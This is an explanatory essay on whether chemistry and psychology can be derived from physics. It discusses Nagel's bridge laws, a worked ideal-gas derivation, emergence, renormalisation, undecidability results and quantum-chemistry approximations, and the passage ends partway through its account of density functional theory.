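# Can chemistry and psychology be derived from physics, and what does the answer mean for modelling human society?

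## What does it mean to derive one science from another?

In the philosophy of science, reduction is the explanation of one theory, or of a whole science, by means of another. In the classic case, the nineteenth-century physicists James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann explained the behaviour of heated gases by the motions of molecules. Reductionism is the much more ambitious view that every science will eventually be reduced to fundamental physics. Philosophers call all the other sciences, including chemistry, psychology and economics, *special sciences*. In the 1930s the logical empiricists Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap hoped to unify all knowledge within a common language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, philosophers now widely accept that there is no hope of a general unification of the sciences by reduction in the near future.

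That leaves open what reduction would require, and here people often defend one claim with evidence for another.

### Composition, determination, derivation

*Composition* is the claim that higher-level things consist entirely of physical things. A brain consists of cells, cells of molecules, and molecules of atoms. *Determination*, which philosophers call supervenience, is the claim that higher-level facts cannot differ unless some lower-level fact differs. If two flasks of gas match molecule for molecule, in position and motion, they also match in temperature. *Derivation* is the claim that someone can obtain the laws or predictions of a higher-level theory from a lower-level one by reasoning or calculation, with every added assumption stated.

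Facts about what an object is made of do not always determine every fact about the object. A banknote consists of paper and ink, but the facts about that paper and ink do not settle whether it is legal tender, which also depends on the people and institutions around it. Physical facts may still determine the note's status, provided they include the physical facts about all those people.

Whether determination can hold without derivation is more contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* describes a dispute over this. Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson argued in the 1970s that thermodynamics, the science of heat, is determined by microscopic mechanics but not reducible to it, partly because mechanics lacks some of the properties that thermodynamics describes. Jeremy Butterfield later used a theorem by the logician Evert Beth to show that if both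 theories have a finite vocabulary and a simple enough logic, determination implies that every higher-level term has a definition in lower-level terms. Hellman and Thompson doubted that real theories meet these conditions. Even if they do, the theorem guarantees only that a definition exists. A scientist who wants a prediction mostly needs to be able to write the definition down and calculate with it, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could.

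Scientists can explain what a thing does by its composition, as when a physiologist explains a heartbeat by what the parts of the heart do. Gillett (2025) argues in *Reduction, Emergence, and the Metaphysics in Science* that philosophers have neglected such explanations, although the scientific debates over reduction centre on them. An explanation by parts can be good even if no one has derived the laws of the whole.

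### Nagel's account and its bridge laws

Later writers either defend or attack the account of derivation that the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave in *The Structure of Science* (1961). On Nagel's view, one science reduces to another when its experimental laws follow logically from the other's theoretical assumptions. Differences in vocabulary are an obstacle because, apart from some trivial exceptions, a valid argument cannot have a term in its conclusion that is absent from its premises. The laws of heat contain the term "temperature" and the laws of mechanics do not, so no law about temperature follows from mechanics alone.

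Nagel therefore set two conditions. The first, *connectability*, requires statements that link each missing term to terms of the more basic theory. Philosophers now call these statements bridge laws. The second, *derivability*, requires the higher-level laws to follow from the basic theory together with the bridge laws.

Nagel considered whether a bridge law reports a connection of meaning, lays down a convention, or states a physical hypothesis. He ruled out the first for temperature, because people who say their milk is at 10 °C are not talking about its molecules, which they usually know nothing about. He thought that whether the law is a convention or a hypothesis depends on how a physicist sets out the theory. If the link between temperature and molecular energy is the theory's only connection to experiment, it cannot be tested and works as a definition. If the physicist also connects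 the theory to experiment in another way, such as through viscosity or the flow of heat, they can calculate the molecular energy without using a thermometer and check whether the link holds.

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows the position and momentum of every particle and all the forces, and can therefore foretell the future in every detail. Nagel wrote that Laplace was "demonstrably in error" if that intelligence obeys the rules of logic. Given only particles and forces, it could list where every particle will be, but it would also need bridge laws to validly conclude that tomorrow will be warm.

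Nagel also insisted that whether one science reduces to another depends on the date at which the question is asked. Thermodynamics reduces to a mechanics that includes statistical assumptions about molecules, but not to the mechanics of 1700. Someone who declares a science irreducible has shown, at most, that it can't be reduced to the theories of their time.

### A worked example: the ideal gas

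*Pressure, Temperature, and RMS Speed*, a University of Central Florida textbook chapter, gives a version of the derivation that Nagel had in mind. It starts with N identical molecules, each of mass m, in a rectangular box of length l with end walls of area A, so the box's volume is V = Al. Pressure is the force per unit area that the molecules exert by hitting a wall.

1. A molecule approaches an end wall at speed vₓ and rebounds at the same speed. Its momentum changes by 2mvₓ.
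2. Before it can hit that wall again it must cross the box and come back, a distance of 2l, which takes a time 2l/vₓ.
3. The average force it exerts is the change in momentum divided by that time: 2mvₓ ÷ (2l/vₓ) = mvₓ²/l.
4. Adding up all N molecules gives a total force F = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/l, where the angle brackets mark an average over the molecules.
5. The molecules favour no direction. The average squared speed is therefore the same along each of the three axes, and ⟨vₓ²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩, the average for the full speed.
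6. Dividing the force by the area A gives p = Nm⟨v²⟩/(3Al), and since Al is the volume, pV = (1/3)Nm⟨v²⟩.

The mean kinetic energy of a molecule is K = ½m⟨v²⟩, so the result is the same as

pV = (2/3)NK.

Temperature appears nowhere in this equation. Everything so far is mechanics plus averaging. Experimenters, however, had found by measurement that dilute gases obey

pV = NkT,

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The two equations agree if

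K = (3/2)kT.

This last equation is the bridge law. It connects a term from the science of heat with a term from mechanics, and with it the measured gas law follows from the mechanical one. It also implies that the mean energy at 20 °C is 6.07 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule whatever the gas, so light helium atoms and heavy xenon atoms at the same temperature have the same average energy. For nitrogen, it implies a typical speed of 511 metres per second.

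The derivation rests on many idealisations. It treats the molecules as so small, compared with the distances between them, that their own volume can be neglected, and it ignores gravity and the attraction between molecules. It assumes that every collision is perfectly elastic, that the walls are rigid, that Newton's laws hold for molecules, and that their motion is random and the same in all directions. It also assumes a very large number of molecules, because the pressure on a surface fluctuates, and the fluctuations are negligible only when there are many collisions. (On a grain of pollen in water they are large enough to see, as Brownian motion.) The rectangular box and the restriction to single atoms only simplify the calculation. Using single atoms lets the physicist leave out the energy of rotation and vibration, but the reason single atoms do not start spinning when they collide comes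 from quantum mechanics, not from the Newtonian premises.

The assumption of randomness deserves the closest scrutiny. The usual methods of mechanics can't be applied because they require the position and velocity of each molecule, which nobody can find out. Nagel's version of the derivation therefore adds a statistical postulate, under which a molecule is equally likely to occupy any of a large number of small cells of position and velocity. This postulate does not follow from Newton's laws.

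The last step is also circular if the only reason to believe the bridge law is that it makes the mechanical equation match the measured one. Nagel agreed that if the gas law were the theory's only consequence, physicists would make little of it, but he pointed to the theory's other results. Without the assumptions that molecules have no size and do not attract each other, the same mechanics leads to van der Waals' law, which fits real gases better. A constant in the gas laws also depends on the number of molecules in a litre of gas, and calculations of that number from heat measurements, Brownian motion and the structure of crystals all agree. These independent checks are the reason to accept the bridge law, and a proposed bridge law between, say, brain states and beliefs would need the same kind of support.

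### What scientists derive is usually a corrected theory

Strict deduction of an old theory from a new one is rare. Galileo's law of falling bodies cannot be deduced from Newton's mechanics, even though the two share a vocabulary and need no bridge law. Galileo's law makes the acceleration of a falling body constant, while on Newton's theory it grows slightly as the body nears the centre of the Earth. If Newton's premises are true, Galileo's law is false, so no valid argument can lead from one to the other.

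In 1967, Kenneth Schaffner proposed the standard repair, which is to derive a corrected version of the old theory from the new one. The corrected version must predict better than the original in almost all cases and explain why the original was wrong yet worked so well. It must also resemble the original in form or give similar numbers. In Schaffner's own example, Arnold Sommerfeld used Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism to derive modified versions of Augustin-Jean Fresnel's laws of reflected and refracted light. Nagel accepted in 1970 that the added assumptions in a reduction could include approximations.

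Critics complain that "close" is vague and that the account doesn't limit which assumptions a scientist may add. In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010) defend a descendant of Nagel's account, holding that the alleged difficulties either disappear on inspection or are real philosophical questions that do not refute it. That seems right for the gas. The complaint about added assumptions has more force in higher-level sciences, because a derivation that takes its crucial numbers from measurements of the system it is supposed to explain assumes part of its answer. The definition of derivation therefore has to include the words "with every added assumption stated", so that readers can see how much of the result comes from the basic theory.

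### The layered picture

In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam set out the best-known plan for extending derivation from physics up to the study of society. They arranged the objects of science in six levels, from lowest to highest: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, single cells, multicellular organisms, and groups of such organisms, including human societies.

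Everything above the lowest level consists entirely of things on the level below. A *micro-reduction* explains the science of wholes by the science of their parts. Micro-reductions can be chained, so if psychology reduces to the biology of neurons, that biology to chemistry, and chemistry to atomic physics, then psychology reduces to atomic physics. This means the reduction can be done one level at a time. Oppenheim and Putnam thought it "hopelessly impractical" to derive one person's behaviour directly from elementary particles, and utopian to skip even a single level.

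They offered all this as a hypothesis that evidence could support or undermine, and much of their paper surveys that evidence. It was strongest at the lower levels. For cells, they could cite the structure of DNA, which Francis Crick and James Watson had worked out a few years before. For social groups, they conceded that reduction had not got very far. Their best example there was economics, which explains markets by the preferences and choices of individuals. But economists take those preferences as given. Nobody had derived them from neurons, so the proposed chain of derivations from atoms to markets was incomplete at the level of the individual person.

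Oppenheim and Putnam's conclusion is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, they used a definition of reduction from earlier work by Oppenheim and John Kemeny, which is less demanding than Nagel's. The lower-level theory must explain all the observations that the higher-level theory explained, and be at least as well systematised, but the higher-level theory itself need not be derived from it. Second, they argued from evolution that because cells existed before animals, and animals formed out of them, it is natural to expect a theory of cells to explain animals. This history is good evidence for composition and fair evidence for determination, but it does not bear on whether anyone can do the derivation.

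Critics came to focus on the step from brains to minds. The subtitle of Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974), "The Disunity of Science as a Working Hypothesis", reverses the title of Oppenheim and Putnam's "Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis". Fodor's argument rests on multiple realizability, the possibility that quite different physical states produce the same mental state.

### In principle, in practice, and two kinds of emergence

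A derivation is possible *in principle* if someone with unlimited computation and data could carry it out, and *in practice* if someone could do so with resources that people could actually have. In their remark about elementary particles, Oppenheim and Putnam deny that a direct derivation is possible in practice, but not that it is possible in principle. Even within physics, some derivations are possible only in principle, because physicists can solve the basic equations exactly only for very small systems.

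The same distinction separates two meanings of "emergence", a term scientists and philosophers both use for higher-level behaviour that seems to go beyond the parts. In *weak emergence*, the parts and their laws determine the behaviour, but it is hard to foresee from them. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, gives the example of cellular automata such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules about their neighbours. Small patterns called gliders form and travel across the grid. They are hard to predict from reading the rules alone, but applying the rules step by step to the starting grid produces them. Chalmers notes that weak emergence depends partly on the observer, because what one observer finds hard to foresee may be obvious to another.

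In *strong emergence*, the parts and their laws do not determine the behaviour, so no amount of calculation could derive it from them. Further basic laws of nature would have to exist. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, conscious experience. He grants that, in the world as it is, a duplicate of someone's brain would have the same experiences, but he thinks this depends on a law connecting physical states with experiences, in addition to the laws of physics. The philosopher Jessica Wilson (2024) draws a similar line in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, where only weak emergence is compatible with a wholly physical world.

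Chalmers argues that a being like Laplace's could in principle deduce all the facts of chemistry, biology and economics from a complete catalogue of the physical facts and the facts about consciousness. On Nagel's account, the being would also need bridge laws. The catalogue covers all of space and time, so the being could deduce next year's prices from where every atom will be next year. This doesn't help forecasters, who have only the laws and the present state of the world to work from. Chalmers knows of no compelling evidence, outside consciousness, that these are insufficient for prediction in principle, but in practice forecasters know only a small part of the present state.

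A successful derivation would not always make the higher science unnecessary. Nagel observed that even if biology reduced to quantum mechanics, the gene theory of heredity might remain the better tool for studying inheritance, because the quantum methods are too cumbersome or require starting conditions that nobody can supply.

### From physics to human affairs

Even if physics fixes every fact about people and their institutions, it doesn't help anyone predict a bank run unless they can derive the run's course from physics with the computers and measurements they have. Where scientists can't make such derivations, they have to find the regularities of each level by observing that level. For example, they study nerve cells in the laboratory, buyers and sellers in economic data, and governments in the historical record. Human affairs involve all of these levels at once, so a model of them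 would have to consist of many models, each with its own data, and include some account of how they fit together.

The argument could fail if derivation works at higher levels than its critics suppose, or if there is some way to learn about many levels together without studying each one separately. We can partly judge how far derivation reaches from past attempts, and the longest record of these is within physics.

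## How much of physics follows from more basic physics?

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert presented a list of unsolved problems. The sixth asked for an axiomatic treatment of physics, and Hilbert later singled out one part of it: showing mathematically how the motions of atoms lead to the laws of continuous matter. The equations of fluids, which describe how density, velocity and temperature change from place to place and over time, are much harder to derive than the ideal gas law, which describes a gas in equilibrium.

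*Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) derives the equations of fluid motion for a dilute gas from Newton's laws. This is probably the best example of a strict derivation of one physical theory from another. Yu Deng received a Fields Medal for his work on Hilbert's problem, according to Spektrum's *Fields-Medaille 2026*.

### From colliding spheres to flowing fluids

The derivation starts with N hard spheres of diameter ε in a two- or three-dimensional box. A sphere that leaves through one side of the box comes back in through the opposite side. Between collisions, each sphere moves in a straight line at constant speed. Collisions are elastic, so they conserve momentum and energy.

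The mathematicians then take two limits. In the *kinetic limit*, N grows to infinity and ε shrinks to zero while, in three dimensions, Nε² keeps a fixed value α, which measures how often a sphere collides. Halving the diameter therefore requires four times as many spheres. Their total volume, which is proportional to Nε³, halves, so the gas becomes more and more dilute although each sphere collides as often as before. In this limit a single function n(t, x, v), the density of spheres at time t with position x and velocity v, replaces the list of individual spheres. It obeys Boltzmann's equation:

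(∂ₜ + v·∇ₓ)n = αQ(n, n).

The left side describes spheres drifting freely. On the right, Q adds the spheres that collisions knock into velocity v and subtracts those that collisions knock out of it.

In the *hydrodynamic limit*, α grows to infinity, so the distance a sphere travels between collisions shrinks to zero. Frequent collisions push the velocities at each place towards a bell-shaped distribution that depends only on the local density, average velocity and temperature. Boltzmann's equation then reduces to equations for these three quantities alone. Depending on the starting conditions, these are either the compressible Euler equations, which describe a gas without friction, or the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations, which describe slow flow with viscosity and heat conduction.

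Other mathematicians had already worked out much of the hydrodynamic limit, but the kinetic limit remained an obstacle. Oscar Lanford had derived Boltzmann's equation from hard spheres in 1975, but only for very short times, and as α grows the derivation has to hold through more and more collisions. Boltzmann's equation treats two spheres that are about to collide as statistically independent. Spheres that have already met, directly or through a chain of other spheres, are not quite independent, and such collision histories accumulate over time. In *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (2024), the same three mathematicians controlled the effect of these histories for spheres in unbounded space, where any small group eventually flies apart. In a box, a few spheres can keep colliding indefinitely, but the 2025 paper shows that such histories are improbable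 enough to neglect.

### The assumptions behind the result

Newton's laws for the spheres are reversible, so reversing every velocity would make the spheres retrace their paths. Boltzmann's equation is irreversible, and entropy increases under it. The difference comes from an added assumption that the spheres' initial positions and velocities are random and, except that spheres cannot overlap, independent of each other. The fluid equations then hold with a probability that approaches one, but exceptional arrangements can still violate them. Reversing every velocity in a gas that has been evolving for a while produces such an arrangement, because its velocities are correlated in exactly the way needed to undo each collision. Like Nagel's derivation of the gas law, this derivation needs a statistical postulate that Newton's laws do not supply.

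The theorem covers only dilute gases, so it doesn't apply to water, whose molecules are always in contact with their neighbours. It models the gas as spheres that don't attract each other, and it leaves out quantum mechanics and any walls the gas might flow past. It also holds only as long as the fluid equations have a smooth solution.

Even for a dilute gas, the result is a theorem about limits. If α grows while ε shrinks, instead of afterwards, Deng and colleagues require α times the duration to stay far below √(log|log ε|), which grows extremely slowly as ε shrinks. For molecules the size of nitrogen's in a box one metre wide, ε is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and √(log|log ε|) is about 1.75, while α for ordinary air is around four million. The theorem therefore puts no bound on the error for the air in a room. Physicists know from measurements that real air obeys the fluid equations.

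Most of physics has never had a derivation even this strict. Yang–Mills theory, from 1954, describes every fundamental force except gravity, but for decades nobody had proved that the full quantum theory was mathematically consistent. The physics blog 4gravitons (2026) explains in *Yang-Mills Exists* that this rarely mattered, because physicists relied on well-tested approximations and simulations. In autumn 2026 OpenAI produced a proof that the theory exists. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), a committee of physicists that checked the proof, wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard part is deciding whether the theorem proved is the one announced. The formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised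 stronger tests, which the proof passed. Any derivation of a higher-level theory raises the same question, because the logic may be faultless while the conclusion concerns a slightly different theory from the one people use.

### Why large-scale laws ignore most small-scale detail

The fluid equations contain very few details of the spheres. A gas of different molecules would obey equations of the same form with a different viscosity. Physicists can explain most clearly why molecular details matter so little in the case of *critical points*, where two phases of a substance merge.

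If someone heats a sealed vessel of liquid and vapour, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until at a critical temperature T_c the difference disappears. This happens at 31 °C for carbon dioxide and at about 17 °C for xenon. Just below T_c, the difference in density follows a power law:

ρ_liquid − ρ_vapour ∝ (T_c − T)^β.

In 1945 the chemist Edward Guggenheim plotted rescaled densities for eight substances, from neon to methane, and found that they fell on nearly the same curve, with an exponent β close to one third. The modern value is about 0.326, while van der Waals' law wrongly gives ½. As they warm, magnets whose atoms can point only up or down lose their magnetisation with the same exponent as these fluids. Physicists call this agreement *universality*.

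Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson explained the agreement in the 1960s and 1970s by *renormalisation*, which amounts to repeatedly coarse-graining a system. The standard illustration is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of "spins" that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours.

1. Divide the grid into blocks, say three spins wide in each direction.
2. Replace each block by a single spin that points the way most of the block does.
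3. Work out which interactions between the new spins would reproduce the large-scale behaviour of the old ones.
4. Shrink the picture so that each block is the size of an original cell, and start again.

Each round changes the strengths of the interactions. Most details that distinguish one material from another get weaker and eventually stop mattering, but a few get stronger, including any departure from the critical temperature. Exactly at that temperature, materials that began with very different interactions converge on the same *fixed point*, a set of interactions that further rounds leave unchanged.

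The exponents follow from how fast things grow near the fixed point. Let t be the distance from the critical temperature and ξ the distance over which spins are correlated. One round with blocks b spins wide multiplies t by some factor λ and, since each new cell is b old cells wide, divides ξ by b. So

ξ(λt) = ξ(t)/b,

and a power law ξ ∝ t^(−ν) satisfies this if ν = ln b / ln λ. The factor λ belongs to the fixed point, so every material that converges on that fixed point has the same ν, about 0.63 in three dimensions. The exponent β comes from growth factors in a similar way. A theorist can therefore calculate an exponent for xenon from a grid of up-and-down spins that contains nothing about xenon.

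The fixed point does depend on the number of dimensions, the symmetry of whatever is ordering, and the range of the forces, so helium has different exponents when it becomes a superfluid. The critical temperature is not universal. Xenon's is 17 °C, which can be found only by measuring it or by doing a calculation about xenon atoms.

### Laws found without knowing what lies beneath

Renormalisation explains a large-scale law by calculating it from the interactions of the parts. Yet it also explains how people could discover and use the law while knowing nothing about the parts, because most facts about the parts do not affect the law. An *effective theory* is a theory that works within a stated range of scales without using the details at smaller scales.

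People used the Navier–Stokes equations long before anyone could derive them from more basic physics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Theory of Fluids Enters the 21st Century* (2026), the equations date from the 19th century and remain enormously successful, although they take no account of the microscopic particles in a fluid. In principle, a fluid's molecules determine its viscosity, but engineers designing a pipe can measure the viscosity and put it into the equations instead of calculating it from the molecules.

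An effective theory can fail outside its range. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, proves that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, where the velocity becomes infinite, in a finite time. No real fluid can do this. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof needs a very contrived external force, and that whether a fluid can develop a singularity without an external force is still an open question. Engineers were mostly untroubled. One researcher told Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, that the equations have "a certain regime of validity", and the singularity lies well outside it.

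Even people who have the right equations may be unable to calculate what follows from them. Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company that specialises in turbulence, told Kovac that a new aeroplane can take a decade and $30 billion to develop. He said about half of that time and money goes on building and testing physical prototypes, because the simulations are not good enough. So a derivation can also fail after the higher-level law is known, when someone tries to predict something from it.

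A complex system need not have a simple effective theory. Physicists can show that the details stop mattering near a critical point, but in a chaotic system the effects of some details grow. Ellis (2005), in *Physics and the Real World*, observes that reliable large-scale laws exist in physics and chemistry but not in psychology and sociology. Renormalisation does not guarantee that such laws exist.

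### Anderson against Weinberg

Physicists have argued for half a century about what all this implies for the standing of fundamental physics. Philip Anderson, who studied solids, opened the argument with *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but he rejected the "constructionist" idea that someone who knows those laws could reconstruct the universe from them. He thought that each level of size and complexity brings new behaviour and needs new concepts, and that working these out takes research as fundamental as any other.

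Anderson's main example was broken symmetry. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top, and the nitrogen passes through the base and back about thirty billion times a second. Over time the molecule favours neither side, as the symmetry of the underlying laws would suggest. Those laws also allow a sugar molecule to turn into its mirror image, but it is so much larger that this never happens in practice, and it stays left- or right-handed. In a very large system, such as a crystal, the observed state can be much less symmetric than the laws. He thought a physicist who knew only the laws would find it very hard to predict which symmetries break.

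In *The Theory of Everything* (2000), Robert Laughlin and David Pines pointed out that physicists already have an equation that covers ordinary matter, the Schrödinger equation for electrons and nuclei, and that it had "revealed exactly nothing about many things of great importance". Their best evidence is that some measurements give exact values even in impure materials. In the quantum Hall effect, a thin sheet of electrons in a strong magnetic field has a resistance of h/e² divided by a whole number, where h is Planck's constant and e is the charge of the electron. The value holds to about one part in a billion, whatever the sample's shape and impurities. An approximate calculation for one impure sample could never yield an exact number, so they argued that the exactness must come from an organising principle that does not depend on the details.

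Steven Weinberg, a particle physicist, defended reductionism in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992) and several essays, as a view about nature and not as advice on how to do research. He argued that if someone keeps asking why a scientific principle is true, the answers lead to more basic principles and converge on a few laws of elementary particles, together with some accidents of history. He used thermodynamics as a test case because the same principles govern steam and magnets. Explaining why they apply to a particular system still requires working from what the system contains. Research funding was also at stake. Weinberg campaigned for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, and Anderson testified against it. Congress cancelled the project in 1993.

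The two sides agreed on more than their heated dispute suggests. Anderson, Laughlin and Pines accepted that the microscopic laws are correct and that large-scale behaviour does not break them. Weinberg accepted that phenomena from turbulence to thought would still need explaining even with a final theory, and that the scientists who study them need their own concepts. Both Anderson and Weinberg can be right, because Anderson's case is mostly about what can be derived in practice, while Weinberg's is mostly about what determines large-scale behaviour and in which direction explanation runs.

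Weinberg and Anderson still disagree about organising principles. Weinberg seems to have the stronger case on critical points, because the renormalisation argument starts from microscopic interactions and shows why most of them don't affect the critical exponents. But the history supports Anderson, because physicists measured the exponents before they could explain them and would hardly have known what to derive without those measurements.

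Ellis, a cosmologist, takes a stronger position than Anderson. He holds that higher levels have causal powers of their own, as when a plan for a bridge moves tonnes of sand and concrete, and that human affairs can't be predicted from the bottom up even in principle. He argues partly that random quantum fluctuations in the early universe could not have made the *Mona Lisa* inevitable. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could have predicted the painting from the early universe, but it doesn't show that the facts about the painting, or about Leonardo's intentions, could have differed while every physical fact, at every time, stayed the same.

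### Questions no algorithm can settle

Anderson's claim was about what physicists can do in practice. Two later results show that some derivations are impossible even with unlimited computing time. Both rest on Alan Turing's discovery in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever. A class of yes-or-no questions is *undecidable* when no single procedure answers all of them correctly. Each question still has an answer, and people may be able to find it in particular cases.

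In *More Really Is Different* (2009), Mile Gu and colleagues studied infinite Ising lattices with a repeating pattern of interactions. They chose the interactions so that the lattice's lowest-energy state records a computation, with successive rows of spins holding successive steps. Large-scale properties of that state, such as its magnetisation, then depend on what the computation does in the long run. No general method can therefore calculate the magnetisation from the interactions, because it would solve a problem that Turing's result shows to be unsolvable.

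Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved a similar theorem about quantum materials in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015). The *spectral gap* is the difference in energy between a material's lowest state and the states just above it. If there is no gap, arbitrarily small amounts of energy can excite the material, which affects how it behaves when cold. For any program, they could specify interactions between neighbouring particles on an infinite two-dimensional grid so that whether the grid has a gap depends on whether the program stops. Therefore, no algorithm can determine for every set of interactions whether there is a gap.

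In both cases the interactions completely determine the large-scale property, but no general procedure can derive it. These are clear examples of the difference between determining a property and deriving it, and they involve no minds or missing laws of nature.

Both theorems concern infinite systems. For a finite grid of quantum spins, the possible energies are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix, and a computer with enough time and memory can calculate them and find the gap. Every real sample is finite, so neither theorem proves that any property of a real object is impossible to calculate. However, physicists routinely study small samples and extrapolate to large ones, and the 2015 result means that this can fail. Cubitt and his colleagues showed that a grid can look gapless at every size up to some threshold and then acquire a gap, or the reverse, and that no general method can calculate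 the threshold. Their examples need particles with an enormous number of internal states and specially designed interactions, and nobody has shown that iron or water behaves this way.

For finite systems, the usual obstacle is the amount of computation required. A full description of the quantum state of 300 two-state spins takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists can often avoid most of this work by exploiting some regularity in the state, but they have to find the regularity first. Chemists face the same kind of growth when they model molecules with more electrons.

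## Has chemistry been derived from quantum mechanics?

In 1929 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that the laws behind "the whole of chemistry" were completely known. The only difficulty, he wrote, was that applying them exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry* quotes this as typical of the view that chemistry is subordinate to physics. Nagel, Oppenheim and Putnam all treated chemistry as a model case of reduction.

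Dirac was right that the equations are hard to solve exactly, and chemists have spent nearly a century finding ways to avoid doing so. Some philosophers of chemistry also doubt his claim that the known physical laws are enough for all of chemistry, because they think even an exact solution would not give the shapes of molecules.

### The equation for a molecule

A wavefunction, written Ψ, describes the state of a molecule. Its squared size gives the probability of finding the molecule's particles in any particular arrangement. For a molecule in a steady state, Ψ obeys the time-independent Schrödinger equation,

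HΨ = EΨ,

where E is the molecule's energy and H, the Hamiltonian, is an operator that adds up every contribution to that energy. In units that give the electron a mass and charge of one,

H = −Σ_A ∇²_A/(2M_A) − Σ_i ∇²_i/2 − Σ_(i,A) Z_A/r_iA + Σ_(i<j) 1/r_ij + Σ_(A<B) Z_A Z_B/R_AB.

The letters A and B label the nuclei, with masses M and charges Z, and i and j label the electrons. The terms are, in order:

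1. the kinetic energy of the nuclei, which depends on how sharply Ψ curves as each nucleus changes position
2. the kinetic energy of the electrons
3. the attraction between each electron and each nucleus, a distance r_iA apart
4. the repulsion between each pair of electrons
5. the repulsion between each pair of nuclei.

Nothing here comes from chemistry. To write down the equation for water, a physicist needs to know only that there are ten electrons, one nucleus of charge 8 and two of charge 1, and how heavy the nuclei are. An *ab initio* calculation starts from this equation and the physical constants, without fitting anything to chemical measurements. (The equation leaves out relativity, which chemists have to add for heavy elements such as gold.)

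Most of the difficulty comes from the fourth term, the repulsion between electrons, which makes the motion of each electron depend on where all the others are. Without it, a chemist could fix the nuclei and solve for one electron at a time. Exact formulas exist for the hydrogen atom and other systems with a single electron, but not for molecules in general.

### How quickly the problem grows

An orbital is a wavefunction for one electron, and a *spin-orbital* is an orbital combined with one of the electron's two spin directions. Chemists build approximate wavefunctions from a fixed list of spin-orbitals. A *configuration* is a choice of which spin-orbitals the electrons occupy, with at most one electron in each. For n electrons and m spin-orbitals, there are m!/(n!(m − n)!) configurations, and the best wavefunction that the list allows is a weighted mixture of all of these configurations.

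| Electrons | Spin-orbitals | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 184,756 |
| 20 | 40 | about 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| 40 | 80 | about 10²³ |

Water has ten electrons, and a laptop can easily handle 184,756 configurations. Benzene, a common solvent, has 42 electrons. Storing one eight-byte number for each of the 10²³ configurations in the last row would take more than 800 billion terabytes. Even 80 spin-orbitals are too few for accurate work on a molecule of that size.

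These numbers show the computation required by only the most direct method. In most molecules, nearly all the configurations have negligible weights, and all the practical methods exploit this in some way.

### The approximations chemists use

Almost every calculation begins with the *Born–Oppenheimer approximation*. Even the lightest nucleus, a single proton, is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and moves much more slowly. Chemists therefore hold the nuclei still, drop the first term of H, and solve for the electrons alone. Repeating this for many positions of the nuclei gives a landscape of energies. Its valleys are stable molecules, and the passes between valleys are the barriers a reaction must cross.

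The philosopher of chemistry Eric Scerri, in *Philosophy of Chemistry*, works through the simplest case, two protons sharing one electron. The calculated energy is −0.6023 hartrees (the hartree is the atomic unit of energy) and the measured one is −0.5967, a difference of about 1%. Most of that difference is the protons' vibrational energy, which chemists can calculate afterwards from how the molecule's energy changes with the distance between the protons.

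The *Hartree–Fock method* averages the repulsion between electrons. Each electron moves in the field of the nuclei and the smeared-out charge of the other electrons. Since that charge depends on the orbitals, the computer guesses the orbitals, calculates the average field, solves for new orbitals, and repeats until they stop changing. The result is the best single configuration. It usually gives about 99% of the total energy, but it leaves out *correlation*, the way electrons avoid each other from moment to moment. The missing 1% matters because the energy of a chemical bond is also a tiny part of the total. In this approximation, a fluorine molecule has more energy than two separate fluorine atoms, which wrongly implies that fluorine gas should split into atoms.

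*Coupled cluster theory* puts the correlation back. It starts from the Hartree–Fock configuration Φ₀ and writes

Ψ = e^T Φ₀, with T = T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

Here T₁ moves one electron at a time into an empty orbital, T₂ moves two together, and so on. The exponential expands to 1 + T + T²/2 + …, so even with only T₁ and T₂, the T₂²/2 term describes two separate pairs at once, with the electrons in each pair avoiding each other. The method is exact if every term in T is included. The most popular compromise, CCSD(T), keeps T₁ and T₂ and estimates the effect of T₃.

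*Density functional theory* avoids the wavefunction of all the electrons. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of electrons at each point in space is enough to fix a molecule's lowest energy. The density ρ depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. In the version that Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham published a year later, the energy of the electrons is

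E[ρ] = T_s[ρ] + V[ρ] + J[ρ] + E_xc[ρ].

Chemists can calculate the first three terms, which are the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that do not interact, the attraction between the electrons and the nuclei, and the average repulsion between electrons. The last term, the *exchange–correlation functional*, contains the rest of the energy. It has the same form for all molecules, but nobody knows that form.

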